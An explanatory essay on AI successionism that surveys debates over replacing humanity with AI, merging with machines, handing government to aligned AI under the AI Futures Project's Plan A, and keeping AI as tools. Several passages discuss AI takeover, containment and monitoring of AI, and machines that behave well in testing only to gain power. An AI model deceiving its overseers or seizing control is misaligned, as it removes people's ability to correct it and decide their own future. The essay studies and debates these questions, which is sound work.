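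Further-loss views hold that the absence of humanity is also a loss. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys the whole future. Henry Sidgwick, whose "point of view of the universe" Sutton borrowed, saw nothing wrong with celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

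Pro-extinctionists believe it would be better if humanity no longer existed, for example because life contains too much suffering or because people destroy other species. Most reject killing. The philosopher David Benatar accepts extinction only if people bring it about by not having children.

The view that counts only those who exist anyway is an equivalence view, and the view that adds H is a further-loss view. The total view is harder to classify. Under it, the result is a loss of 50 billion if nothing replaces the ten billion humans, but a gain of 40 billion if the artificial beings do. Torres notes that some such theories are pro-extinctionist if "humanity" means *Homo sapiens*.

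Many people who write about extinction define "humanity" to include more than biological humans. Bostrom has defined it as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include non-biological descendants with at least comparable moral status. On these definitions, a world in which happy machines had replaced every human would not count as human extinction. Two people can therefore agree that preventing extinction is urgent but disagree about whether machines should replace humans.

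Finneron-Burns rejects the broad definitions. She argues that if a virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason, humanity would be over even though human bodies survived. But she thinks humanity's survival also requires human bodies, because it matters to people that their own kind has reason, culture and flourishing. On her definition, replacement by machines is extinction however well the machines live. This is closer to what most people mean by the word, but it doesn't follow that replacement would be bad, and Shiller, who uses "extinction" in the same sense, recommends it.

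### Successors that might feel nothing

The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça made a more cautious proposal in 2024. They imagined that humanity faced imminent, unavoidable extinction, perhaps from runaway climate change or a pandemic. In that case, they argued, it would be better to leave AI successors than to leave nothing, if those successors carried on as much as possible of what is valuable in human beings. They regarded extinction as a tragedy and presented their proposal as insurance.

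In his commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), Alexandre Erler objects that the effort of building successors as insurance against extinction would be better spent on preventing it. He adds that the insurance might fail in the case that worries AI researchers most, because a superintelligence that had escaped control could stop anyone from building successors. Lavazza and Vilaça had anticipated this worry and suggested that a network of successors might be ready in time to fight back. Erler answers that friendly machines strong enough to do that could probably save humanity too. He concedes that nobody can guarantee that prevention will work, so it makes some sense to think about the worst case.

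Erler's other objection also applies to Shiller. Lavazza and Vilaça allowed that the successors might have no subjective experience, and suggested that people could in some sense survive in successors that kept their memories, beliefs and desires. Erler asks how many people would choose extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of anything, even if they wrote a great novel that no conscious being would ever read. Probably very few would. Someone who values knowledge or achievement for its own sake might see a little value in a planet of such machines, but it is hard to believe that such a planet would be worth giving up ten billion conscious lives.

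If the machines feel nothing, their welfare in the example is 0 instead of 9. Let p be the chance that they are conscious and as happy as their designers intended, and suppose that otherwise they feel nothing. On the total view, replacement is then better only if

p × 90 > 50,

which means that p must be above 56 percent. This is some protection against replacement, but it weakens as the number of machines grows. With the same resources, people might be able to run a trillion machines. These would have a total welfare of 9,000 billion if they were conscious, so a chance of 0.6 percent would be enough. A risk that they suffered would count against creating them and would grow with their number too.

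Shiller calls doubts about machine consciousness reasonable, but argues that they leave the moral question open because a better theory of consciousness could remove them. He is right, but this is also a reason to wait. Humanity could wait another century and still create the machines, but it could not correct the mistake if it had already died out in favour of unconscious ones.

Torres cited the insurance proposal in a footnote on creating artificial descendants and objected to what Torres called its "digital eugenics". Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, answered that he and Lavazza had never wanted to do away with biology or replace humanity. He is right, since the successors they propose would appear only once humanity was already doomed. The word "eugenics" also makes a proposal sound shameful before anyone has examined it.

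Vilaça's other complaints are weaker. He says Torres accuses philosophers of neglecting the subject without having reviewed their work, and he cites two Google Scholar searches that returned 259 and 174 results. These counts are weak evidence of how many of the papers are relevant. He also complains that Torres imagines superintelligent killers without evidence that they are likely, and warns that such exotic threats distract people from other threats. But Torres is sceptical of those threats too, and asks only how bad such an extinction would be if it happened. Torres's three categories can be useful even if no such extinction ever happens.

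### Worthy successors and better forests

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella has given the idea of replacing humanity a slogan and brought people together around it. He wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI with so much more ability and moral value than humanity that it should determine the future of life. He compares life to a flame and humanity to one of the torches that carry it. Every torch eventually burns out, he argues, so people who care about the flame should pass it to a better torch before then. He dismisses the hope that people will stay in charge forever as an "Eternal Hominid Kingdom".

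*AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (Today's General Counsel, June 2025) summarises a *Wired* report on Faggella's symposium in San Francisco. About 100 people, including AI researchers and philosophers, met in a $30 million mansion to discuss what should come after humanity. Faggella also held a symposium in New York that year. Some attendees may have been merely curious, or opposed, so the attendance shows interest in the question more than agreement with Faggella.

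The image of the torch makes replacing humanity look easier to accept than it is. A torch is valuable only for the flame it carries, so nothing is lost when it goes out. People's lives matter to them, apart from any life they pass on. Faggella also expects a successor's moral value to follow from its intelligence and ability to survive. Neither gives a being moral worth, since a chess program would then have more of it than an infant.

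Shiller avoids this mistake by ranking lives according to how good they are for those who live them. But he still needs designers who know what makes a life good. One critic of successionism illustrates the difficulty with a parable. A stranger in a wood offers you a much "forestier" forest, with plastic plants, and drones instead of birds. You say you prefer real plants. The stranger asks what you like about them, and you answer that they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have insects living in them. The stranger promises plastic plants with more of all these qualities, and accuses you of depriving future generations.

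The critic argues that people value more in a forest than they can list, so a forest built from the list may leave something out, and that happiness, love and meaning are harder to describe than forests. The critic also observes that single measures of value go wrong when someone maximises them. Under one standard definition of complexity, for instance, maximising it would produce random noise. Faggella answers with his own term, "potentia", which roughly means all the powers that help living things to persist. His critic thinks the new word only hides the problem.

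One reader replied that a plastic forest is just a bad forest, and described a much better one. Its trees would be as tall as redwoods, have natural handholds for climbing, and bear peaches and walnuts. Glowing mushrooms would light the paths at night, nothing would bite, and the wolves would never attack people. Loggers have cut down 96 percent of the old redwood forest on the American West Coast, so anyone who defends today's woods as they are is defending something people have already damaged. Another defender of the worthy successor said that the idea is about which kind of process should shape the future, and does not assume that AI must replace people.

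The reader is right that some forests are better than others, and some possible lives are surely better than present human ones. But people would still be there to walk in the better forest. If the designers left something out, visitors would notice and could ask for it back. The reader also wanted to keep some forests as they are. Replacing humanity would remove everyone who could tell what was missing, and the machines might be content without it. The parable is therefore a good argument for making changes gradually and keeping humans to judge them, but it does not show that no artificial life could be better than a human one.

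### Prejudice or loyalty

Shiller thinks people resist the argument out of attachment to their own species, and compares this attachment to bias in favour of one's own race or sex. The British philosopher Bernard Williams rejected that comparison in his essay "The Human Prejudice". *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) explains and defends Williams's essay.

Williams argued that no ranking of species is built into the universe, so there is no neutral point of view from which humans are more or less important than other beings. Human ethics comes from humans, and in human ethics "it's a human being" is already a reason to treat someone in certain ways. Critics want to replace this reason with a property such as rationality or the ability to suffer. Williams asks why those properties should count. If critics answer that the properties matter to people, being human matters to people too. If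 they answer that the properties are simply better, they seem to think they are "being cheered on by the universe".

Williams imagined aliens, wiser and better than people, who conclude that the universe would be better off without humans. He suspected that his opponents would have to collaborate with the aliens. Other people could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a small nation defends its culture against a larger one. *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a Speaking of Research post about a similar alien invasion, quotes the only question Williams thought was left, "Which side are you on?", and his warning that "hopes for self-improvement can lie dangerously close to the risk of self-hatred".

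Savulescu objects that a racist could use race in the same way, as a basic reason that needs no further support. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work. Racists usually do offer reasons, such as claims about intelligence, and those reasons are false. This reply doesn't fully meet the objection, because a racist who offered no reasons would still be wrong. Williams still needs to explain why loyalty to a species is more acceptable than loyalty to a race.

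A set of lecture notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, points out that people can judge from a human point of view that humans are not more important than other beings, so Williams's opponents don't have to believe in a view from nowhere. Grau accepts that Williams has no real argument against someone who values rationality and sentience but not humanity. Williams's argument therefore at most permits people to be loyal to their species, without requiring it.

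The AI researcher Nina Panickssery argues for loyalty without relying on a theory of value. She admits it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required human bodies. But she prefers her own family to strangers with similar qualities, and would not sterilise her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. She feels the same about her species. She does not object to gradual change if each generation comes from the last and approves of the next, as when apes slowly evolved into humans. It would have been different, in her view, if chimpanzees had farmed llamas for meat, and the llamas had become clever and good, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and taken over the planet.

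One reader answered that a preference is not justified just because it is inborn, since he works hard to suppress an inborn urge to hurt people who oppose him. But acting on that urge would hurt someone, whereas a couple who have a baby instead of building a robot do not harm the robot, because it does not exist and has no wish to. This is also the best answer to Savulescu, because a preference for human descendants, unlike racism, has no victims at this stage.

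The answer would be much weaker once conscious machines existed. They would have interests, and loyalty to humans would not excuse cruelty to them, any more than loyalty to one's family excuses cruelty to the neighbours. People could still refuse to die out for the machines' sake, just as nobody has to give up their home to a happier family.

### Hendrycks against the utilitarians

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 9 September 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, accused utilitarians at AI companies of endangering humanity. The essay is about total utilitarians, who accept the total view and think people should act on it. Since they count everyone's welfare equally, he argues, they would have to give all resources to AI systems that could turn those resources into much more happiness than people can. Critics of utilitarianism had long imagined such a being, which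 they called a "utility monster". Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman renamed it a "super-beneficiary" and described a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get the rest.

That compromise resembles the mixed future in the table, but it does not reassure Hendrycks. He says that nobody can control the future so precisely, and that utilitarians who had to choose between humans and happy machines would almost certainly choose the machines. He imagines the public voting to keep people in charge, and utilitarian employees releasing AI systems that can take over because they think human control would deprive the universe of too much happiness. He considers such utilitarians more dangerous than accelerationists because their view sounds kind, and because Critch guesses that it is about twice as common in the industry.

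Hendrycks's evidence about the companies is weaker than his philosophical argument. Much of it consists of marriages, a shared house and old connections between people at Anthropic and the founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. These ties make it more likely that people share some ideas, but they do not show what anyone would do in an emergency. Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction.

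*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended the essay to the people it criticised, and several of them objected in the comments. One said that effective altruists are almost obsessively worried about human extinction. A utilitarian may also want people to stay in control, because machines might feel nothing, or suffer, or fail to create a good future. Another commenter pointed out that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue whatever goals it had, so even someone who wanted a universe of happy machines would need to solve the alignment problem first.

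These replies show that utilitarians have strong reasons to oppose the machines companies could build today. They do not answer Hendrycks's main point, because all of those reasons could disappear. If researchers solved alignment and found good evidence that machines were happy, a total utilitarian would have little reason to keep billions of humans.

The commenters also complained that Hendrycks assumes impartiality is wrong because he dislikes its conclusions. Slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. The comparison is a fair warning against trusting one's dislikes, but slaves were real people whom their owners were harming, while most of the beings in the utilitarian's calculation will exist only if someone decides to create them.

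Hendrycks has proposed a theory of his own. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, multiplies the wellbeing w of each being by its connectedness c to the person judging, and adds up the results:

Σ c × w

A parent may therefore care more about a child than about a stranger and still give the stranger some weight. In the example, ten billion humans at 5 outweigh ten billion artificial beings at 9 unless the artificial beings are more than five ninths as connected to the person judging as the humans are. This leaves out an adjustment that the theory makes for copies. A machine that had learned from almost everything people have written, and had been a friend for years, might well be that connected, so the theory makes replacement harder to justify but does not rule it out.

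*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, from the blog Bentham's Bulldog, goes further and argues that the theory could favour replacing everyone on Earth with people very similar to oneself, even if they were less happy. It also objects that similarity has no moral importance. The theory would require you to rescue a stranger's child before your own if the stranger's child had a mind more like yours. A commenter on the forum noted that the illustrative figures in Hendrycks's paper give a family dog about 75 percent as much weight as all strangers from different cultures combined. These objections are serious, and a defence of loyalty to humanity would do better to rely on actual relationships, as Panickssery's does, than on similarity.

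### Who may decide for everyone

Shiller's ban on force makes extinction very hard to reach, because practically everyone would have to agree to it for hundreds of years. Suppose that 99 percent of people accept the argument and that each of their generations is half the size of the last. After 18 generations, or about five centuries, fewer than 40,000 of them would be left. Torres gives 40,000 as the highest estimate of the smallest population that can sustain itself. But if the other 1 percent, about 83 million people, refuse and each of their generations is a fifth larger than the last, they would have about 2.2 billion descendants in the same period.

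Anyone who wanted to be sure of replacing humanity would therefore have to overrule the people who refused. A superintelligence might do this without violence by persuading people not to have children, but if it manipulated them, they would not really have agreed. This conflict between voluntary choice and extinction also applies to Faggella's worthy successor. A hundred people in a mansion may decide what they would like to come after them, but they may not make that decision for everyone else.

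A newsletter essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, defends handing control to AI, but not replacing humanity. It answers the worry that this would disenfranchise people by arguing that keeping humans in charge could disenfranchise far more beings, since future digital minds may greatly outnumber people and have no say. It suggests giving AI systems basic political rights and letting humans keep the resources near them, so that humans still take part in the decisions they care about most.

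If people are going to create billions of conscious machines anyway, the argument has some force, because a small human minority would rule a very large population without its consent. But people can also decide not to create them, and a being that never exists is not deprived of a vote. It would be odd to take power from humans who already exist for the sake of voters nobody has made yet, especially when the people making those voters could also choose how they vote.

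Hendrycks wants governments to keep utilitarians from shaping AI, and suggests that this will become easier once companies depend less on individual researchers. He is right that a few employees should not decide humanity's future in private. But a government that screened researchers for their moral philosophy would be deciding which views about the future people may act on, and could use the same power against his own views. It could guard against the danger he describes more directly by forbidding anyone to release a system that might take control, whatever their reasons.

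## Merging with machines, living under their care, or keeping them as tools

People who want superintelligence but not the end of humanity have to explain how humans would live alongside minds more able than their own. Most imagine one of three arrangements: humans join their minds to machines, let trustworthy machines govern, or keep machines as tools and still make the decisions themselves.

| | Who makes the final decisions | What has to be true | Main threat |
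|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | people with machine parts | the human part does not hold the machine part back, and the person survives the change | machines with no human part do better |
| Care | machines | people can tell which machines deserve trust before giving them power | a mistake that nobody can undo |
| Tools | people | people can check what machines do, and rivals accept the same limits | competition rewards whoever checks least |

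### Joining with the machines

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of merging with machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected tiny robots in the bloodstream to link people's brains to computers, until most of their thinking took place outside the brain. Once machines redesigned themselves, he wrote, "unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow" (quoted in Stewart, 2024, *The human biological advantage over AI*).

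Sam Altman gave a different reason in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post. He argued that if people and machines both want to dominate the planet, they will come into conflict, so they had better be on one team. He thought the merger had already begun, since phones already direct what people do, and that it might end with electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. But a friendship would leave two separate minds, one of them controlled by the chatbot's owner. Altman has also considered the more drastic kind of merger. Torres reports that he signed up with Nectome, which hopes to preserve brains well enough that they can be copied into a computer later.

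Elon Musk helped found the implant company Neuralink in 2016. He argues that people take in information quickly through their eyes but pass it on slowly, by typing or talking, so a faster link to computers would help them keep up. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that he still expects superintelligence to make humans "like pet Labradors", but backs technology that would give people a continued advantage. Neuralink's early patients are paralysed people who use the device to control a computer by thinking.

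A faster link between brain and computer may not help healthy people much, because human thought is slow. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that people think and act at about ten bits a second, whether they are typing, talking or playing a video game. Their senses take in far more, around a billion bits a second. If that is right, speech and typing already carry most of what a person could send through an implant.

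Scott Alexander reaches a similar conclusion in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). His answer to whether humans and AI will merge is "not by default". Surgeons could implant guns in people's arms, but nobody wants one, and an implanted calculator would be little better than a hand-held one. Cochlear implants are a partial counterexample, because they restore a lost sense and no hand-held device does this as well. Alexander thinks a real merger would mean rewiring every part of the brain, and that the result would soon be worse than AI alone.

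His evidence comes from chess. For about ten years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, grandmasters working with chess programs could beat programs playing alone. Then the programs improved so much that the human no longer added anything. It is hard to say exactly when this happened. Players in correspondence chess are allowed to use programs, but almost every top-level correspondence game now ends in a draw, which would hide a small human contribution.

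Suppose that a program makes a mistake on a share e of its moves. Its human partner corrects half of these mistakes, but also replaces 2 percent of the good moves with bad ones. The human helps if

0.5 × e > 0.02 × (1 − e),

which holds when the program gets more than about 3.8 percent of its moves wrong. With a program that gets 10 percent wrong, the team gets only 6.8 percent wrong. With one that gets 1 percent wrong, the team gets about 2.5 percent wrong, and the human would do better to leave it alone. The human is as good at chess as before, but corrections are worth less when there is less to correct.

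Chess suits Alexander's argument because everyone agrees on the aim. In other activities, people also help decide what to aim for. A machine might run a school more efficiently than a head teacher who had merged with one, but run it for the wrong purpose. So a human part can be worth having even when it makes the whole slower. But keeping it would be safe only where being slower is not a disadvantage. A merged trader who paused to consult the human part would lose money to a machine that did not. Alexander expects that by the time merger is possible, AI will be well past the stage at which humans help, so the few rich eccentrics who tried it would be only slightly less far behind than everyone else.

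### Whether a copied or remade mind is still the person

David Chalmers's 2010 paper arguing for superintelligence also considered two ways of moving a mind into a computer. In one, surgeons replace 1 percent of a man's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. He notices nothing, and after a hundred months no biological brain is left. If he survives each operation, he seems to survive them all. The weakness of this argument is that small changes can add up to a large one, as when someone removes a heap of sand grain by grain.

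In the other case, a machine scans a man's brain without harming it and starts a copy in a computer. The man is still there, so the copy appears to be someone else. If the scan had destroyed his brain, the copy would be exactly the same, and it is hard to see how killing him could have made the copy him. Chalmers was more confident that people would survive gradual replacement than copying. Derek Parfit thought that identity matters less than people suppose, and that having a future person with your memories and character is about as good as ordinary survival.

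No experiment could settle whether a person survives being copied, because the copy would sincerely report having survived either way. People would have to decide beforehand whether to be copied, and those who declined would need some protection from those who accepted.

A merger that preserves more of the person does less to help them compete with machines. A perfect copy of a human brain could run faster than the original, but it would have to change a great deal to match a mind that understood things no human can. If the machine part of a merged mind did a million times as much thinking as the part that came from the brain, it would be odd to say that the person was in charge.

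The technology is also far behind AI. Scientists finished mapping the brain of an adult fruit fly in 2024, and a human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons. Superintelligent machines might finish developing the technology quickly, but then merger would depend on their willingness to help.

### Handing control to trustworthy machines

Some people who doubt that humans can keep up with machines would rather choose good machine rulers than compete. Mills reported in November 2026 that some Anthropic employees think humanity should hand authority to superintelligent systems once they can prevent disasters better than people. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once the cars have a better safety record than human drivers.

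Dario Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency. He distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it finish a task such as designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). The evidence against his denial is thin. Zvi Mowshowitz found nothing closer to handover in Amodei's record than a 2023 company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and he doubts that the slide had full approval (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Being Against Handoverism*). But the distinction between tasks and government is less clear than Amodei suggests. Mills notes that *Machines of Loving Grace* describes, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems decide how to distribute resources, a task that is also much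 of what governments do.

The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and five colleagues. They recommend a course called Plan A, which the AI Futures Project announced in July 2026 as "the least bad plan we currently know of". If the AI race continues, they expect humans to lose control of their AI systems. Even if companies managed to align the systems, they think a handful of people might end up ruling the world.

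Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A, explains how it works in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop racing. Inspectors trace about 98.5 percent of the world's AI chips, and each country moves its chips to data centres that the other can monitor. Companies keep training AI within a capability limit that both governments raise together. Development pauses in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the greatest human geniuses. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. Billions of the genius-level systems work on alignment, while others work on problems such as disease.

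Around 2040, when people are very sure that AI systems are aligned, people hand them the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer" for themselves. An American president would still make day-to-day decisions, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and would refuse to fire them for someone attempting a coup.

The reason for a handover is that by then people would be the main danger. The treaty might collapse, as arms treaties often do. A country that had hidden the missing 1.5 percent of chips could build a decisive weapon after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips would eventually let anyone train a dangerous system in secret. With aligned machines holding the weapons, nobody would need to hurry, and the machines could take until 2100 to make superintelligence safe.

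Torres describes Plan A as a handover of all power, which would create a future for people rather than with them. On Alexander's account, people would still control a good deal, including taxes, schools and most laws. But the machines would control the weapons and so could overrule any of those decisions, which would make this succession even if they never did so.

### What the machines would have to be like

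William Stewart argues that no machine could ever be fit to lead. In his view, people know murder is wrong because they have felt pain and loss, while a machine without a nervous system could only calculate, so its ethics might change whenever its calculations did. He compares such a machine to a psychopath who has learned to act kindly. The worry about stability is reasonable, but feeling pain has not stopped people from committing atrocities, and a good judge does not need to have suffered every crime that comes to court. Stewart also claims, but does not show, that nobody could ever build or simulate a nervous system.

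In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo asks how anyone could tell whether an AI was benevolent. Plan A proposes years of testing, constant monitoring and perhaps a new kind of AI whose properties people can prove. This is much better than anything companies do today. But a machine that behaved well only to gain power would pass the same tests as an honest one, and no test can fully imitate a situation in which the machine really has power. A proof would help only if people had correctly stated what they wanted to prove.

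Teslo's main objection, which would apply even to a perfectly kind machine, is that people would become "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer chose. Teslo sees no place in such a civilisation for democracy, or for the consent of most of humanity. Elsewhere, Alexander has gone further than Plan A, writing that if people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, they might as well tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". An adult whose wise parents made every important decision for him might be richer and healthier than his friends, but lack the control they have over their own lives.

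The blogger Jack Despain Zhou dislikes the idea of living under "loving, paternalistic intelligences" for similar reasons. One of his examples in Zhou (2026), *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, is a friend who asked Claude to improve a computer-assisted speedrun of a Pokémon game he had never run. The friend had a world record within a couple of days, but he hadn't learned how to make such a run himself.

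One reply is that human self-determination has often gone badly. A Forethought essay argues that if people hand control to AI systems, they should choose systems that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions, because other systems might lock in the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century. A society that had locked in its beliefs in 1700 would have kept slavery. But machines that drew their own moral conclusions would sometimes have to act against people's wishes, which makes Teslo's question about consent harder to answer.

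People could in principle give that consent by voting for a handover, but at present they probably would not. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research survey of just over 2,000 Americans, which found that they do not consider Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. Opinion might change if the machines governed a few willing places well. But even a unanimous vote would bind people not yet born, unless they could reverse it.

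### Whether a handover could be reversed

A constitution could require a new vote every twenty years, with the machines giving back control if they lost. Aligned machines would presumably obey the result, but the vote matters most if the machines are not aligned, and people would then need a way to force them out. A would-be dictator could seize whatever means they kept for this, perhaps a switch that shut down the data centres, and use it to remove the veto meant to stop him. Without such a means, people would depend on the machines' promise to give back control.

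Governments could reduce this problem by dividing the means of reversal so that, say, thirty parliaments had to act together. This arrangement would be hard for a dictator to capture, but it would also be slow, and a machine able to govern the world might be able to influence all thirty. Reversal would also become harder with time, because after forty years few people would know how to run a power grid or command an army without AI. In Plan A's story, an intelligence explosion begins soon after the handover, and human force would have little effect after that.

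An invented example shows how sure people should be before permanently handing control to machines. Suppose that with humans in charge there is a 0.5 percent chance each year of a catastrophe as bad as a hostile takeover. Over fifty years the risk reaches 22 percent, so a handover with a 10 percent chance of going wrong is safer than never handing over. But if ten more years of research would cut the risk of a bad handover from 10 percent to 2, waiting is safer still, because those ten years add a risk of only about 5 percent, for a total of about 7. The case for an early handover therefore depends on human government being very dangerous, or on research having stopped making progress. The example also gives no value to self-determination, which would be a further reason to wait.

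### Keeping machines as tools

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above ability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned for a revised version to guide its work from 2027. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, called for keeping AI as a tool at Daniel Faggella's worthy-successor symposium in New York.

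Leaders at other companies use similar language. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept handing society over to AI, and Altman called the idea "terrible". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of talking about tools and human control without changing what they build. According to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with Amodei.

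A tool in this sense may be far more capable than its user, as a chess program is, but the user has to be able to stop it and check its work. Checking takes time. An employee who spends 20 minutes checking each task an agent finishes can approve 24 in an eight-hour day. A rival's employee who checks only one task in ten can be responsible for 240. The careful company survives only if unchecked mistakes cost its rival enough to cancel out that advantage, and mistakes become rarer as the agents get better.

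This is already happening in AI research. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), and speeds up the development of the next model. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, as saying that handoff is easy to oppose in principle, but that organisations succeed by giving more and more of themselves to AI. People may end up approving decisions they do not understand, which is close to gradual disempowerment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within five to twenty years nobody will know what is happening in finance, politics or science.

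Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, has suggested that people might keep control of very capable systems by using aligned AI to monitor other AI and to stay ahead of misaligned systems, so that none was ever strong enough to endanger the world. Barak thinks the current path leads to a quick loss of control instead, and that success would require a limit on the speed of progress. He does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz concludes that every alternative to handover is unstable or worse, except not building superintelligence.

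That conclusion may be too strong, because governments can change what competition rewards. Airlines compete, but none gains by flying without pilots, because the law forbids it. A law that required a person to approve certain decisions, and made companies pay for the harm their agents did, would remove much of the gain from not checking. But it would have to apply in every country with strong AI, and inspectors would need to tell real approval from a person clicking "yes" 240 times a day. Microsoft's code is not enough by itself, because it covers only Microsoft's models.

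### Whether obedient machines would be slaves

Richard Sutton objects to the proposal to keep machines as tools. At the Toronto conference where he compared AI systems to fellow citizens, he said it would be unethical to treat powerful ones as mere slaves (Rifat).

Whether Sutton is right depends on whether the machines have moral worth, which does not come from ability. If a machine can suffer or has wishes of its own, it would be hard to defend owning it, copying it at will and deleting it when a better model comes out. Suleyman has argued that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious. That would answer Sutton's objection if it also kept machines from being conscious, but nobody has a reliable test for consciousness.

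A designer could also make a machine that wanted only to serve. It would not suffer from servitude the way human slaves did. Many people would still object to creating a mind as capable as a person's and giving it no interest in its own life. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza have argued on these grounds that machines with human-like moral status should be designed to value themselves.

But Sutton's objection does not require people to give machines power. Doctors may isolate a patient with a dangerous infection without treating the patient as a slave, provided they do it for no longer than necessary and take the patient's interests seriously. Similarly, people could owe conscious machines a decent existence, and refuse to create more, while keeping the ability to stop any that threatened others. Such machines would no longer be merely tools, but people would still be in control.

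### Whether more able beings keep less able ones

Torres argues against the "coexistence view", on which posthumans run the world but ordinary humans live on. Torres thinks the humans would end up being replaced, because they would be useless to the posthumans while using land and energy that the posthumans believed they could put to better use. Torres asks why posthumans would keep people for more than a moment, and adds that some posthumans might think they had moral reasons not to.

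The argument assumes that able beings keep less able ones only when the less able are useful. Horses, which Butler thought people might come to resemble, are a fair test. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915. Cars and tractors then took over their work, and by 1960 there were about 3 million. Torres would predict this decline, but horses did not die out, because people liked riding and looking at them, and their numbers have since recovered somewhat.

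People treat gorillas in the same mixed way. The number of mountain gorillas has grown from about 250 in the early 1980s to more than 1,000 today because people guard them, although tourists' fees pay for much of the work. Over part of the same period, hunters and miners in the eastern Congo cut the number of Grauer's gorillas by more than half. People also look after relatives who will never be able to work, most without expecting anything in return. So a group that isn't useful can still survive, depending on whether someone with power cares about it and how much they must give up to care for it.

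The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so machines that had spread into space and could collect the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving the planet to humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky has replied that a billionaire could give you the same fraction of his fortune, less than a hundred dollars, without noticing, but he will not do so just because you ask. Machines would have to care about people at least a little to make even this small sacrifice. The sacrifice would also be larger in the early years, when machines are still confined to Earth and want the same land and electricity as everyone else.

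Torres's argument is therefore strongest against merger, where those who declined to merge would depend on the goodwill of people who had changed beyond recognition. Under Plan A, designers would choose machines that cared about humans, so Torres would have to show that the designers had failed or that the care would fade. It might fade as the machines kept redesigning themselves. If each new generation had a 99.9 percent chance of keeping its concern for people, that concern would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand generations. To raise that chance to 99 percent, the risk of losing the concern in each generation would have to be about one in 100,000.

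## How people fare where machines already lead

People in a few fields have carried on after machines surpassed them in ability, though nobody has yet lived alongside a superintelligence. Chess programs overtook the best human players around 1997, and Go programs did so in 2016. AI is now proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades or centuries.

Being surpassed by machines can affect people's skill, their livelihood and the meaning they find in what they do, sometimes in different directions. A player might improve by studying with a program, earn less from tournaments and enjoy the game as much as ever.

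### Chess since Deep Blue

Millions of people still enjoy chess, even though a phone can beat the world champion. Chess.com opened in 2007, ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022. Many of those accounts are idle, and the pandemic and *The Queen's Gambit*, a 2020 television series about a fictional champion, probably brought in more players than computers did.

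Prize money for the world chess championship has fallen. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990, and the 2024 match had a prize fund of $2.5 million, worth about a third as much after inflation. Machines are probably not the main reason, because the sum depends on what a few sponsors will pay, and Kasparov and Karpov had a famous rivalry. Many strong players now also earn money by streaming their games and teaching online. They hardly have to compete with programs for an audience, because very few people watch the programs' own championships, even though the play is much better.

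Chess programs, which no longer benefit from a grandmaster's help, may have made grandmasters better players. *Computers and chess masters* examined more than 11.6 million moves by elite players and found that the quality of play rose steadily over four decades, with no jump in the late 1990s, when strong programs reached home computers, or in the late 2010s, when programs began to use neural networks. Only the youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s. Programs could explain the steady rise, but so could better coaching and larger collections of past games. Gukesh Dommaraju, who became world champion in 2024 at eighteen, trained without programs until he was about as strong as a grandmaster.

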